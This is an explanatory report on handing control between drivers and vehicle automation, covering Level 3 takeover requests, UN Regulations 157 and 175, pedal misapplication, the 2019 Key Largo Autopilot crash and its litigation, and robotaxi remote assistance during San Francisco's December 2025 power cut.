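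*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) treats a driver's readiness as having several parts. A driver may have her eyes on the road before she understands what is happening, and may want to step in before she can steer safely. These parts develop at different speeds, so a driver's first input does not fully measure her readiness. Similarly, the first officer of Lion Air 610 took the control column as soon as the captain asked him to, but he did not know about the trimming that had kept the aircraft level.

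Takeover time and the quality of driving afterwards may also depend on different factors. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of experiments and driver models, finds that time budget, repeated exposure, handheld tasks and silent failures (in which the automation stops without warning) significantly influence takeover time. For control after the takeover, it adds trust, fatigue, alcohol, the type of request and several other factors. A tired driver could therefore reach the brake as quickly as usual but still drive badly afterwards.

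Researchers have not agreed on how to measure good driving. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, from sideways acceleration to heart rate and drivers' own ratings. One common measure is the minimum time to collision, which is the shortest time in which the car would have hit something if it had kept its speed and path. A driver can improve it by braking hard, which is uncomfortable for her and may surprise the driver behind. Researchers who score only the distance from the obstacle ahead would count this braking as a success.

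### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang's synthesis used a real car. A simulator lets researchers block a lane in front of a distracted driver without hurting anyone, but drivers who know they are safe may feel less need to hurry, which would make simulated takeovers slower than real ones. Participants also usually know that the experiment is about automated driving, and a session is too short to reproduce months of uneventful commuting. Both of these differences would make simulated takeovers faster.

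The main figures from real traffic come from road tests in California. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi collected data on 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, and the average takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the average in Zhang's synthesis.

California required companies to use trained test drivers, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, so these results do not show that ordinary drivers are twice as fast on real roads. The test drivers were more like an attentive Level 2 driver than someone reading in a Level 3 car. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, also attributes the variation in these tests to drivers' trust and experience.

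There are few studies of ordinary Level 3 drivers on the road. Vasta and Biondi searched for comparisons between Level 3 and manual driving and found only one on-road experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulators may still show the correct direction of an effect even if the number of seconds is wrong. If so, there is good reason to believe that putting down a phone also takes time on the road, but much less reason to set a car's time budget at the seven seconds that worked in a laboratory.

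### Four ways to give control back

In the simplest handoff, the automation turns off as it issues the request. Some of the experiments in Zhang's synthesis worked this way. This leaves no doubt about who should be driving, but it is only reasonable if the driver is already watching the road with her hands near the wheel. At Level 3, it could leave no one controlling the car for several seconds.

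A staged handoff starts earlier. The car might ask the driver to pause her film and look ahead, then tell her about the roadworks, and transfer control only once she appears ready. Bainbridge's plant operators prepared similarly by arriving early. Zhang's data provide some support for advance notice. Drivers who could anticipate the request responded about half a second faster, although few studies tested this.

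Feng considers how a conversational AI system could manage these stages. A driver who glances at the road and says she is ready may have understood the scene, or may just be complying. The car could ask her which lane is open, but answering would take time and attention. On a test track, conversation affected drivers' sleepiness and visible engagement, but the researchers did not establish whether it improved their takeovers.

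Each stage of the handover should also leave either the driver or the car clearly in control. The McCain's crew transferred steering and the two propeller shafts separately, and were worse off halfway through than at the start. A car that handed over steering a few seconds before the brakes could create the same confusion, so it would be safer to prepare the driver in stages and then transfer all the controls together.

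An adaptive time budget gives slower drivers more notice. The car predicts the driver's takeover time, perhaps from the position of her hands, feet and eyes, and adds a buffer. One Chinese research team based its budget on how distracted the driver was and how many takeovers she had already made. It tested buffers of three, four, five and six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within its chosen limit.

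This approach makes sense because a fixed time budget that suits an attentive driver will be too short for a distracted one. But it depends on a prediction, and the most dangerous error is to underestimate how long a slow driver will take. If the predicted takeover time is three seconds and the car adds four, a driver who takes six has one second left. A model that predicts well on average could still make this error with the distracted drivers it was meant to protect.

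The right time budget for a takeover depends on the car's speed as well as the driver. One study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In the published version of *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026), Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget rises above the predicted takeover time and worsen once it is longer than necessary. They had earlier presented this curve as a hypothesis that still needed validation, and nobody has established where its peak lies. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, which suggests that some drivers would welcome budgets that others find tedious.

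A driver's time budget for taking over cannot be longer than the car's advance notice of the problem. A car can know about a motorway exit many minutes ahead, but it may detect a load falling from a lorry only when it happens. Liang limits her adaptive budgets to planned situations with little urgency and leaves sudden ones to automated responses. In sudden situations, and when drivers never respond, the remaining option is a car that can stop itself.

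### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a history of the amendments, the version that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes.

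The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) calls the takeover request a *transition demand* and its duration the *transition phase*. Both planned events, such as a motorway exit, and unplanned ones, such as bad weather or missing lane markings, can trigger the demand. The demand must not endanger anyone, and an active system has to manage every situation, including its own failures, so an abrupt switch that left a distracted driver to deal with the danger would not comply.

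The system must also make it easier for the driver to take over. As soon as it issues a transition demand, it must suspend whatever she is watching on the car's displays. It must also control equipment such as the wipers, lights and demister so that she can see the road when she takes the wheel. These measures don't address a phone or book in her hands, even though handheld devices slow takeovers more than fixed screens do.

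If the driver does not resume control during the transition phase, the system must perform a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which is designed to minimise risk to the people in the car and other road users and typically brings the car to a stop. A severe failure of the system or the vehicle can also trigger this manoeuvre. The system performs a separate *emergency manoeuvre* when a collision is imminent, meaning that the car could avoid it only by braking at 5 metres per second squared or harder.

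At 130 km/h, a car braking at that rate needs about 130 metres to stop. A driver with Zhang's average takeover time would travel 98 metres before acting. A human override would usually come too late here, so the regulation relies on an automatic response, as Bainbridge advised for industrial plants.

The minimum risk manoeuvre also changes what happens to drivers who are slow to take over. Mercedes-Benz, one of the few companies to have sold a Level 3 car, gives drivers ten seconds, according to Liang. With the invented distribution above, about three drivers in 1,000 would not have acted by then. Under Regulation 157 their car would be stopping, which is much safer than an abrupt handoff that leaves nobody driving, but may still be dangerous on a motorway.

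The danger depends on where the car stops. The regulation's possible stopping places include hard shoulders and emergency lanes, but also the slowest lane of traffic and the lane the car is already in. A car stopped in a live lane is safe only if everyone behind it notices it in time. The rules on lane changes reduce this risk by allowing a suitably equipped car to move out of traffic before it stops.

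The regulation defines a severe vehicle failure as one that impairs automated driving and would also affect manual driving, such as loss of power or brake failure. Handing control to the driver is not an independent backup for these common-cause failures. If the brakes fail, for example, she would be using the same brakes as the automated system.

The manoeuvre is also designed for a driver who does not respond. It offers less protection when a driver responds too quickly, because her input has priority over the system's steering, braking or acceleration. If she grabs the wheel before she has understood the road, she may take over from a car that was handling the situation when she is not yet able to handle it herself. The same priority lets her override the system at any time, using the steering and pedals she knows from ordinary driving.

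The 2023 amendments made the handoff more useful but also harder. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. To give the driver the same time at the higher speed, the car must identify problems more than twice as far ahead. If its sensors cannot detect them at that distance, it has to get the information from a map or another vehicle, slow down before the handoff, or handle the problem itself.

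The newer UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which correspond to Level 2. According to its text on EUR-Lex, these systems do not completely take over the driving task, so the driver remains responsible. The regulation allows a wider range of assistance features than the earlier steering rules did, but the driver must keep supervising. A UN working party has since sent supplements to both regulations for a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

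The distinction is clear in law but may be less clear to the driver, since the car can steer and control its speed under either regulation. If a car offers both levels, a driver who thinks it is at Level 3 when it is at Level 2 has made a mode error, and may be waiting for a takeover request that the car is not designed to give at Level 2.

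## Car pedals as the practised override

Every driver has practised braking. It slows any car, and in most cars it also switches off the cruise control, so a driver who distrusts the automation can brake first and work out what is wrong afterwards. But the accelerator is only a few centimetres from the brake, and the same foot works both. In *pedal misapplication*, a driver presses one pedal while meaning to press the other. In the most dangerous case, the driver means to brake, presses the accelerator, and presses harder as the car speeds up.

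### The right intention and the wrong pedal

In the 1980s, American drivers reported that their cars had surged forward at full power, often just after they set off, and that the brakes had failed at the same moment. Engineers usually found nothing wrong with either system. In *Unintended Acceleration*, a 1989 review in *Human Factors*, the psychologist Richard Schmidt argued that the drivers had meant to brake but had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The signals that move a muscle vary slightly each time, so the foot's path varies too, and very occasionally it lands on the wrong pedal.

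Unlike in the habit slips that Norman described, where the wrong habit takes over, the driver here carries out the right habit but her foot lands on the wrong pedal. People rarely look at their feet, so when the car immediately speeds up, she concludes that the brakes have failed and pushes harder. The car then goes faster still, which seems to confirm her conclusion. Schmidt thought that panic could keep a driver in this loop for several seconds, although she only has to lift her foot to end it.

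The Detroit Bureau describes a crash in New York in which the driver mistook the accelerator for the brake and pressed it so hard that its metal linkage bent. Drivers may remain certain afterwards that they braked. In *Djemil v. Tesla Inc* (2023), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, a man insisted that he had pressed the brake of his Tesla Model X. The plaintiffs' own expert examined the car's log and thought the cause appeared to be pedal misapplication, though the plaintiffs challenged the reliability of Tesla's evidence.

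### How often it happens, and to whom

*Pedal Application Errors* (Lococo, Staplin and colleagues, 2012), commissioned by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety agency, drew on crash databases, news reports, case studies and the experience of specialists who help people return to driving. According to Claims Journal (2012), the study covered more than 2,400 crashes in North Carolina and nearly 900 news reports. Women were driving in nearly two-thirds of these crashes, although about 60% of drivers in all crashes are men. Drivers over 76 and under 20 were also over-represented.

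The age pattern appeared in the state's records as well as the news reports, so it does not simply reflect which crashes journalists choose to cover. The researchers could only suggest reasons for the difference between men and women. Women may drive more in car parks, where these crashes are common, and shorter drivers may fit their cars less well. The specialists had seen pedal errors among clients, some of them young, who did poorly on tests of executive function, which includes planning and switching between tasks.

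Nobody knows how common pedal misapplication is. Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Safety Advisory Targets “Pedal Error”* reports an estimate of about 16,000 crashes a year in the United States. Smith, Sherony and Gabler, in *Identification and Characterization of Pedal Misapplication Crashes Using National and State Datasets*, searched written crash reports and found pedal misapplication in 0.22% or more of crashes in a national survey, weighted to represent the country, and 0.10% in North Carolina. They warned that these figures might be too low because the search could find only cases that somebody wrote down.

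Event data recorders store pedal positions and speed from the seconds before a crash. A driver who tries to brake hard but presses the wrong pedal will push the accelerator harder than anyone does in normal driving, according to *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior Using Event Data Recorders*. *Methodology for the Identification of Pedal Misapplication using Event Data Recorders* found signs of this error in 4.6% of weighted events, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.20%. Some of those drivers may have accelerated hard on purpose, so the 4.6% figure could be too high.

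In Britain, TRL's *Pedal Misapplication Study* found that about 49% of the cases in its crash sample happened as the driver started the car and set off. This matches the reports Schmidt was trying to explain, and software can recognise the error most easily in this situation.

### Software that refuses the accelerator

A pedal-error system compares how the driver presses the accelerator with what the car's sensors detect nearby. If she presses it hard with a wall just in front of the car, the system cuts the power or applies the brakes. This reverses the usual override, because a program stops what a person is doing.

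UN Regulation 175 sets common rules for approving these systems. It is dated 13 November 2024, entered into force on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties (United Nations, 2024). Countries that recognise these approvals do not have to make the systems compulsory, but Japan will require them in new models of passenger cars with automatic transmission, from September 2028 for domestic models and a year later for imported ones.

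In the regulation's original test, the car stands 1 metre and then 1.5 metres from an obstacle while the tester presses the accelerator to the floor. The car must either avoid the obstacle or hit it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have without the system.

A short calculation shows why the driver cannot do this herself. For a car that accelerates from rest at *a* over a distance *d*,

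time to impact = √(2*d* / *a*)

impact speed = √(2*ad*)

A car accelerating from a standstill at 3 metres per second squared hits a wall 1.5 metres away after one second, at 10.8 km/h. If the wall is 1 metre away, it takes 0.8 seconds. Drivers in Zhang's takeover studies took more than twice as long on average to take control.

The test is narrow because the same press means different things in different places. The odds that a press is a mistake are

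odds of a mistake, given the evidence = odds beforehand × (how often mistakes produce this evidence ÷ how often deliberate presses do)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one accelerator press in ten million is a mistake and that half of all mistaken presses go to the floor. Drivers almost never floor the pedal deliberately with a wall a metre ahead, so suppose that only one deliberate press in a billion there goes to the floor. If a driver does floor the pedal there, the odds are 50 to 1 that it was a mistake. On a motorway slip road, one deliberate press in a thousand might go to the floor, so the odds are 20,000 to 1 that a floored press was deliberate. A system that refused every floored press on slip roads would endanger thousands of merging drivers for each one it saved.

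Engineers are cautiously extending the tests. ISO (2025), the international standards body, has published a test method for a car that accelerates from standstill towards another car, forwards or in reverse. A draft second part covers a car moving at creeping speed with a pedestrian in front of it. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 175* lists 2025 proposals for a new series of amendments to the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error*, negotiators are also working on a global technical regulation, and the latest listed session was in May 2026.

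None of these tests resembles a driver who presses the accelerator lightly, on purpose, at 100 km/h without watching the road.

### Key Largo, 25 April 2019

George McGee was driving home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, in a 2019 Tesla Model S. He had switched on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that controlled the car's speed, kept its distance from the car ahead and steered it within its lane. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph, the speed limit on this road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it up to 62 mph, according to Claims Journal (2025).

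He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists facts that both sides accepted. While McGee held the accelerator down, the car kept steering, but the cruise control would not brake. A message to this effect had appeared on the display about 66 seconds before the crash. The car's computer detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no collision warning and did not brake. Autopilot disengaged with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact.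 At 62 mph, the car covered about 46 metres in that time.

The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking, which is separate from cruise control. They agreed that Autopilot stayed engaged when a driver pressed the pedal up to 20% of the way, and that McGee had not pressed it further. The pedal may not have been the reason the emergency brakes didn't work. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, thought the likely causes included the lighting, the car's speed and the angle of the Tahoe.

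McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. He also thought the car would help him avoid collisions, and that if it came to a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it". These beliefs are consistent, since he apparently expected to deal with the signs himself and the car to deal with obstacles. If he was relying on the cruise control to brake, he had made a mode error, because he had suspended that function with his own foot.

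McGee had also become practised at getting round Autopilot's lockout, which disabled the system for the rest of a trip after repeated warnings to hold the wheel. He had been locked out 23 times in three months. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot, after an average of two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout.

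### Benavides v. Tesla

The victims' side argued that the design was defective because drivers could use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, the system checked for hands on the wheel instead of eyes on the road, and the car neither warned nor braked for obstacles it had detected. They also said that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately and had oversold the system. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the victims' lawyer showed the jury a 2016 statement by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the braking system could detect anything, even an alien spaceship. McGee had not heard Musk's claims, so they are better evidence of what buyers in general might expect than of what he believed.

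Tesla answered that McGee had told the car to go. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world would have stopped under those conditions in 2019. Emergency braking at the time reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, and the Tahoe was side-on and off the road. The program that had identified it was collecting data for future features and could not operate the brakes. According to Tesla, a car that braked for objects outside its lane would also brake for nonexistent hazards, which could cause a rear-end crash and teach people to ignore warnings.

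This is a good argument about braking, but it does not fully address the other two complaints. Tesla counted more than 70 models with driver assistance. One restricted the feature to approved roads and four monitored the driver with a camera, so both safeguards were rare in 2019 but technically possible. Tesla replied that the one restricted model, a Cadillac, needed tighter limits because it allowed hands-free driving.

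The sides also disagreed about causation. McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed, and drivers without Autopilot have run the same stop sign. Mary Cummings, another expert for the victims, conceded that she could not know whether he would have picked up the phone in an ordinary car. Moore thought that without automated steering McGee would have had to pay more attention to the road to keep the car from drifting. Tesla pointed out that McGee's hands had been on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. That counts against the idea that he had left the steering entirely to Autopilot, but it also shows that a hands-on-wheel check is a poor measure of where a driver is looking.

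Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025) but let the claims about design and warnings go to a jury. Carrier Management (2025) quotes her view that the victims had enough evidence that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in their injuries. McGee's admission that he had driven unsafely did not end the case. He was not a defendant at trial because he had already settled.

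On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault and McGee 67%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Singleton Schreiber, the law firm that represented the victims, says the jury faulted Tesla for allowing Autopilot on unsuitable roads and monitoring drivers inadequately. Tesla contends that the verdict doesn't show which theory the jury accepted. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that a car should brake while its driver is pressing the accelerator.

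Tesla also says that a pre-trial agreement caps what it owes at $172 million, a claim the victims' side disputes (Michigan Public, 2025). In February 2026 Bloom upheld the full verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September the victims argued that defects in the car contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open in November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

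### What each control switches off

A driver can oppose a driver-assistance system with either pedal or the steering wheel. On a Tesla of that period, each did something different.

| Driver's action | Cruise control | Automated steering |
|---|---|---|
| Press the brake | Switches off | Switches off |
| Press the accelerator | Lets the car go faster and stops braking, then resumes when the driver releases the pedal | Continues |
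| Turn the wheel firmly | Continues | Switches off |

Of the three overrides, only the brake gives the driver full control of the car. If she turns the wheel, she takes over the steering, but the car still controls its speed. It does this because a driver who swerves round a pothole may not want to slow down suddenly in traffic. But if she nudges the wheel by accident, she may assume from the steady speed that Autopilot is still on and let go of the wheel, leaving nobody steering.

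When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified 467 crashes that fell into three patterns. In 111 of them, the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off the automated steering. In the largest group, 211 crashes, a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in front of it when an attentive driver would have had time to respond. These counts do not give a crash rate, because they don't include how far people drove with Autopilot on.

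NHTSA reported that other manufacturers' systems, unlike Tesla's, paused when the driver steered and resumed automatically afterwards. It thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. But a system that resumes automatically can leave the driver unsure whether it is steering, as in Herrmann's parking example.

The investigation also supports the complaint about monitoring. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that NHTSA described a mismatch between "weak usage controls and high control authority". The system did a lot of the driving but little to make sure the driver was watching. The agency also thought the name Autopilot suggested that drivers were not in control. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

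In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention, and suspended people who repeatedly ignored the warnings. Cummings thought the update would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been under suspension that day. That is plausible given his record, though he might instead have changed his habits to avoid a suspension, as Moore suggested. Either result would have made the crash less likely.

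The recall did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened a second investigation to check whether the update had worked, and told Tesla that it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars. Fourteen of those crashes involved either a frontal collision or inadvertent disengagement.

### When software should doubt the driver

Software can obey the brake pedal almost without exception. An unnecessary stop may cause a rear-end collision, but drivers behind are supposed to leave enough room to stop, and the driver who brakes usually has a reason, which designers do not need to identify.

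The accelerator is harder to interpret because a driver may press it for several reasons. McGee wanted to go faster than 45 mph, and pressing the accelerator allowed him to. The same press also stopped the cruise control from braking. That is sensible when a driver is overtaking, but when he has held the pedal down for a minute, the press is little evidence of whether he wants the car to brake. A designer could let the driver speed up and still have the car give a loud warning as it approaches a junction, since a false warning does less harm than false braking. It is doubtful, though, whether the sensors of 2019 could have given such a warning reliably at night.

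It makes most sense for a car to ignore the accelerator when the driver is very unlikely to have pressed it deliberately and ignoring it leaves the car safe. A car stopped in front of a shop window meets both conditions. A car trapped on a level crossing by a lowered barrier meets only the first, so its driver needs a way to override the car. Pressing harder is a poor signal, because drivers also do that when they mistake the accelerator for the brake. Lifting the foot completely and pressing again would be better evidence of intent, although a driver who thinks she is pumping a failed brake might do the same.

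## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

A robotaxi carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so no one on board can brake when the software can't handle a situation. These cars operate at SAE Level 4, where the system must handle its own failures within a limited area and set of conditions. The companies that run them still employ remote staff to help.

In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a network link, whereas in *remote assistance* the person gives information or advice and the car keeps control. A remote agent might tell the car whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle. After a Waymo robotaxi struck a schoolchild in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and then gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

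In early 2026, seven companies described the role of their remote staff to the US senator Edward Markey. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only advise. Tesla said it allows remote driving as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

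Waymo's agents respond when a car sends a request but do not watch the cars, so the software has to detect a problem before a person can help. If the software is confident in a wrong decision, it does not send a request.

### From the request to the reply

Suppose that a car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have lost power. Waymo designed its software to treat this as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, but the car sometimes asks an agent to confirm that it can go. The delay has four parts:

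time to reply = request travels + wait for an agent + agent decides + reply travels

Waymo told Markey in a letter that the median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, so a round trip takes about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The system also has to assign the request to a free agent certified for that type of question, who then looks at the scene and answers. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question itself before the agent replies. The software checks the agent's answer against current conditions and can reject it.

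In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office objected that network delays varied from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, with no federal standard for what is safe. It cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The concern is reasonable when a person is steering remotely, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. The delay matters much less when a car is stopped at a junction, provided the car checks for new hazards before it moves. The wait for a remote agent could be far longer than the network delay, and it grows when many cars request help at once.

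### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote staff for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

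Waymo has not disclosed how many requests the cars sent. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and describes "a concentrated spike" in requests, but gives no number. The later filing doesn't give one either, though it does report 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, a figure Waymo first tried to keep confidential.

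The number of stops does not measure how often cars asked for help, because it leaves out every request that an agent answered promptly and includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. It also counts some cars more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in at least 63 cases.

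Waymo attributes the slow replies to a cautious confirmation rule it adopted early in its deployment, when it had fewer vehicles. The rule had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have delayed requests further, but Waymo's filing does not list this as a cause.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The timeline supports him, because after the first signals went dark, Waymo had about five hours before the surge to relax the rule or take cars off the road. It began recalling some cars at about 3 pm, but did so because its own facilities had lost power.

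Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Marking the region should help in another power cut if someone does it early enough, but it would not help if the cars had trouble for some other reason.

### How a shared pool of staff saturates

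A simple calculation shows how quickly a well-staffed service can fall behind. All the figures in it are illustrative. The average number of staff who are busy at any moment is

busy staff = requests per hour × minutes per request / 60

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes one minute on average, about 17 staff are busy at any time. The company would need more than 17 because requests arrive unevenly. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of nearly three minutes with 17 staff and under a second with 25. On these figures, 25 staff would seem to be enough.

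| How often each car asks | Requests per hour | Staff needed to keep up | Backlog added per hour with 25 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 60 minutes | 1,000 | 17 | None |
| Every 40 minutes | 1,500 | 25 | None on average, but no spare capacity |
| Every 15 minutes | 4,000 | 67 | 2,500 |
| Every 5 minutes | 12,000 | 200 | 10,500 |

The last column gives the rate at the start of a surge. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once it contains most of the fleet. If each car drives for four minutes between requests, a fleet of 1,000 cars with 25 staff would settle at about 100 cars moving, 25 getting an answer, and 875 waiting for 35 minutes each.

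Waymo's agents probably answer in much less than a minute. If each request took ten seconds, the worst case in the table would need about 33 staff instead of 200. In the formula, faster answers, fewer requests and more staff can substitute for one another, but a company cannot hire and certify agents during a blackout.

A staffing ratio alone is weak evidence of whether remote staff can keep up with requests. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be more than enough on a normal day, when requests are unrelated, but far too few when a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same question, a common-cause failure. Waymo plans its staffing from past requests by city and time of day, and those records include few city-wide blackouts. Agents elsewhere can help with a local surge, but cars in other cities may then wait longer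 too.

Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will reduce the number of robotaxis in service if necessary. This limits requests for help before the queue grows too long. It works less well once cars are already stuck, because they may have to cross the same dark junctions to return to their depots. San Francisco received the most reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides.

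### What a car should do without an answer

Under Aurora's safety requirements, a missing reply must not make a lorry unsafe. If nobody responds, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars can also look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection. In December, though, cars with a pending request waited for the reply. A time limit would cover this case by making the car stop waiting after a set number of seconds and apply a rule stored on board.

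At a dark signal, the car already has a rule to follow, the four-way stop, and Waymo's cars evidently followed it at thousands of junctions that day. Pulling over is a sensible second choice where there is room. A minimum risk manoeuvre that ends in a traffic lane may be acceptable for one car, but hundreds of cars doing so can block a city. Photographs from that Saturday show some robotaxis blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

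The best rule for answering one question can be dangerous for another. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not explain the agent's mistake.

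The car would have been safe if it had stayed stopped until the bus left. If it had been allowed to proceed after a time limit without a reply, it would have committed the same violation as it did after the remote staff's wrong answer. Cars should therefore be programmed to keep waiting for a school bus.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether the agent had seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems likely to explain the reply. The agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and the bus's stop arms were still out after the reply, so a picture half a second old should have shown them.

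His office had a stronger case against the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But the car in Austin asked for help because it was unsure whether the signals were active, so it could not tell that the answer was wrong. Waymo could send such questions to a second agent before releasing a stopped car, but every extra check would add to the queue.

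### When firefighters have to move the car

Police and firefighters sometimes need to override a robotaxi that is in their way. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes the steps, each of which delays a crew going to a fire. A firefighter walks up to the car and tries to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, the firefighter talks to the company through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so that the firefighter can drive it away.

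According to the city's records, Waymo cars obstructed three emergency responses on 20 December. At about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a car to make room for other crews. This was well before the surge in requests, so overloaded agents do not explain it. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers phoned Waymo about the car at 5:28 and again at 5:55. In the third case, a car blocked a fire crew in Chinatown, and a dispatcher trying to have it removed was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

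Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city thinks its records miss many incidents because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four.

At a hearing in March, Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to SFCTA. The hotline was the emergency services' means of override and was supposed to back up remote assistance, so both failed at the same time. A more independent override would let an authorised firefighter release the car on the spot. Waymo would then have to stop other people from using it, which is a real concern in San Francisco, where activists disabled robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic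 cones on their bonnets.

### The rules and disclosures of 2026

California had begun to address these problems before the power cut. A 2024 law, AB 1777, required a dedicated emergency phone line, a way for remote staff to immobilise a car, and a way for emergency officials to move it or have it moved. The California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions apply from 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When officials electronically close off an emergency area, robotaxis must leave it within two minutes, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

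The two-minute rule is more useful, because a company could answer every call in 30 seconds and still leave the car where it is. But a robotaxi stuck behind others may be unable to comply. The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size, area or hours. Previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit, and it seldom did.

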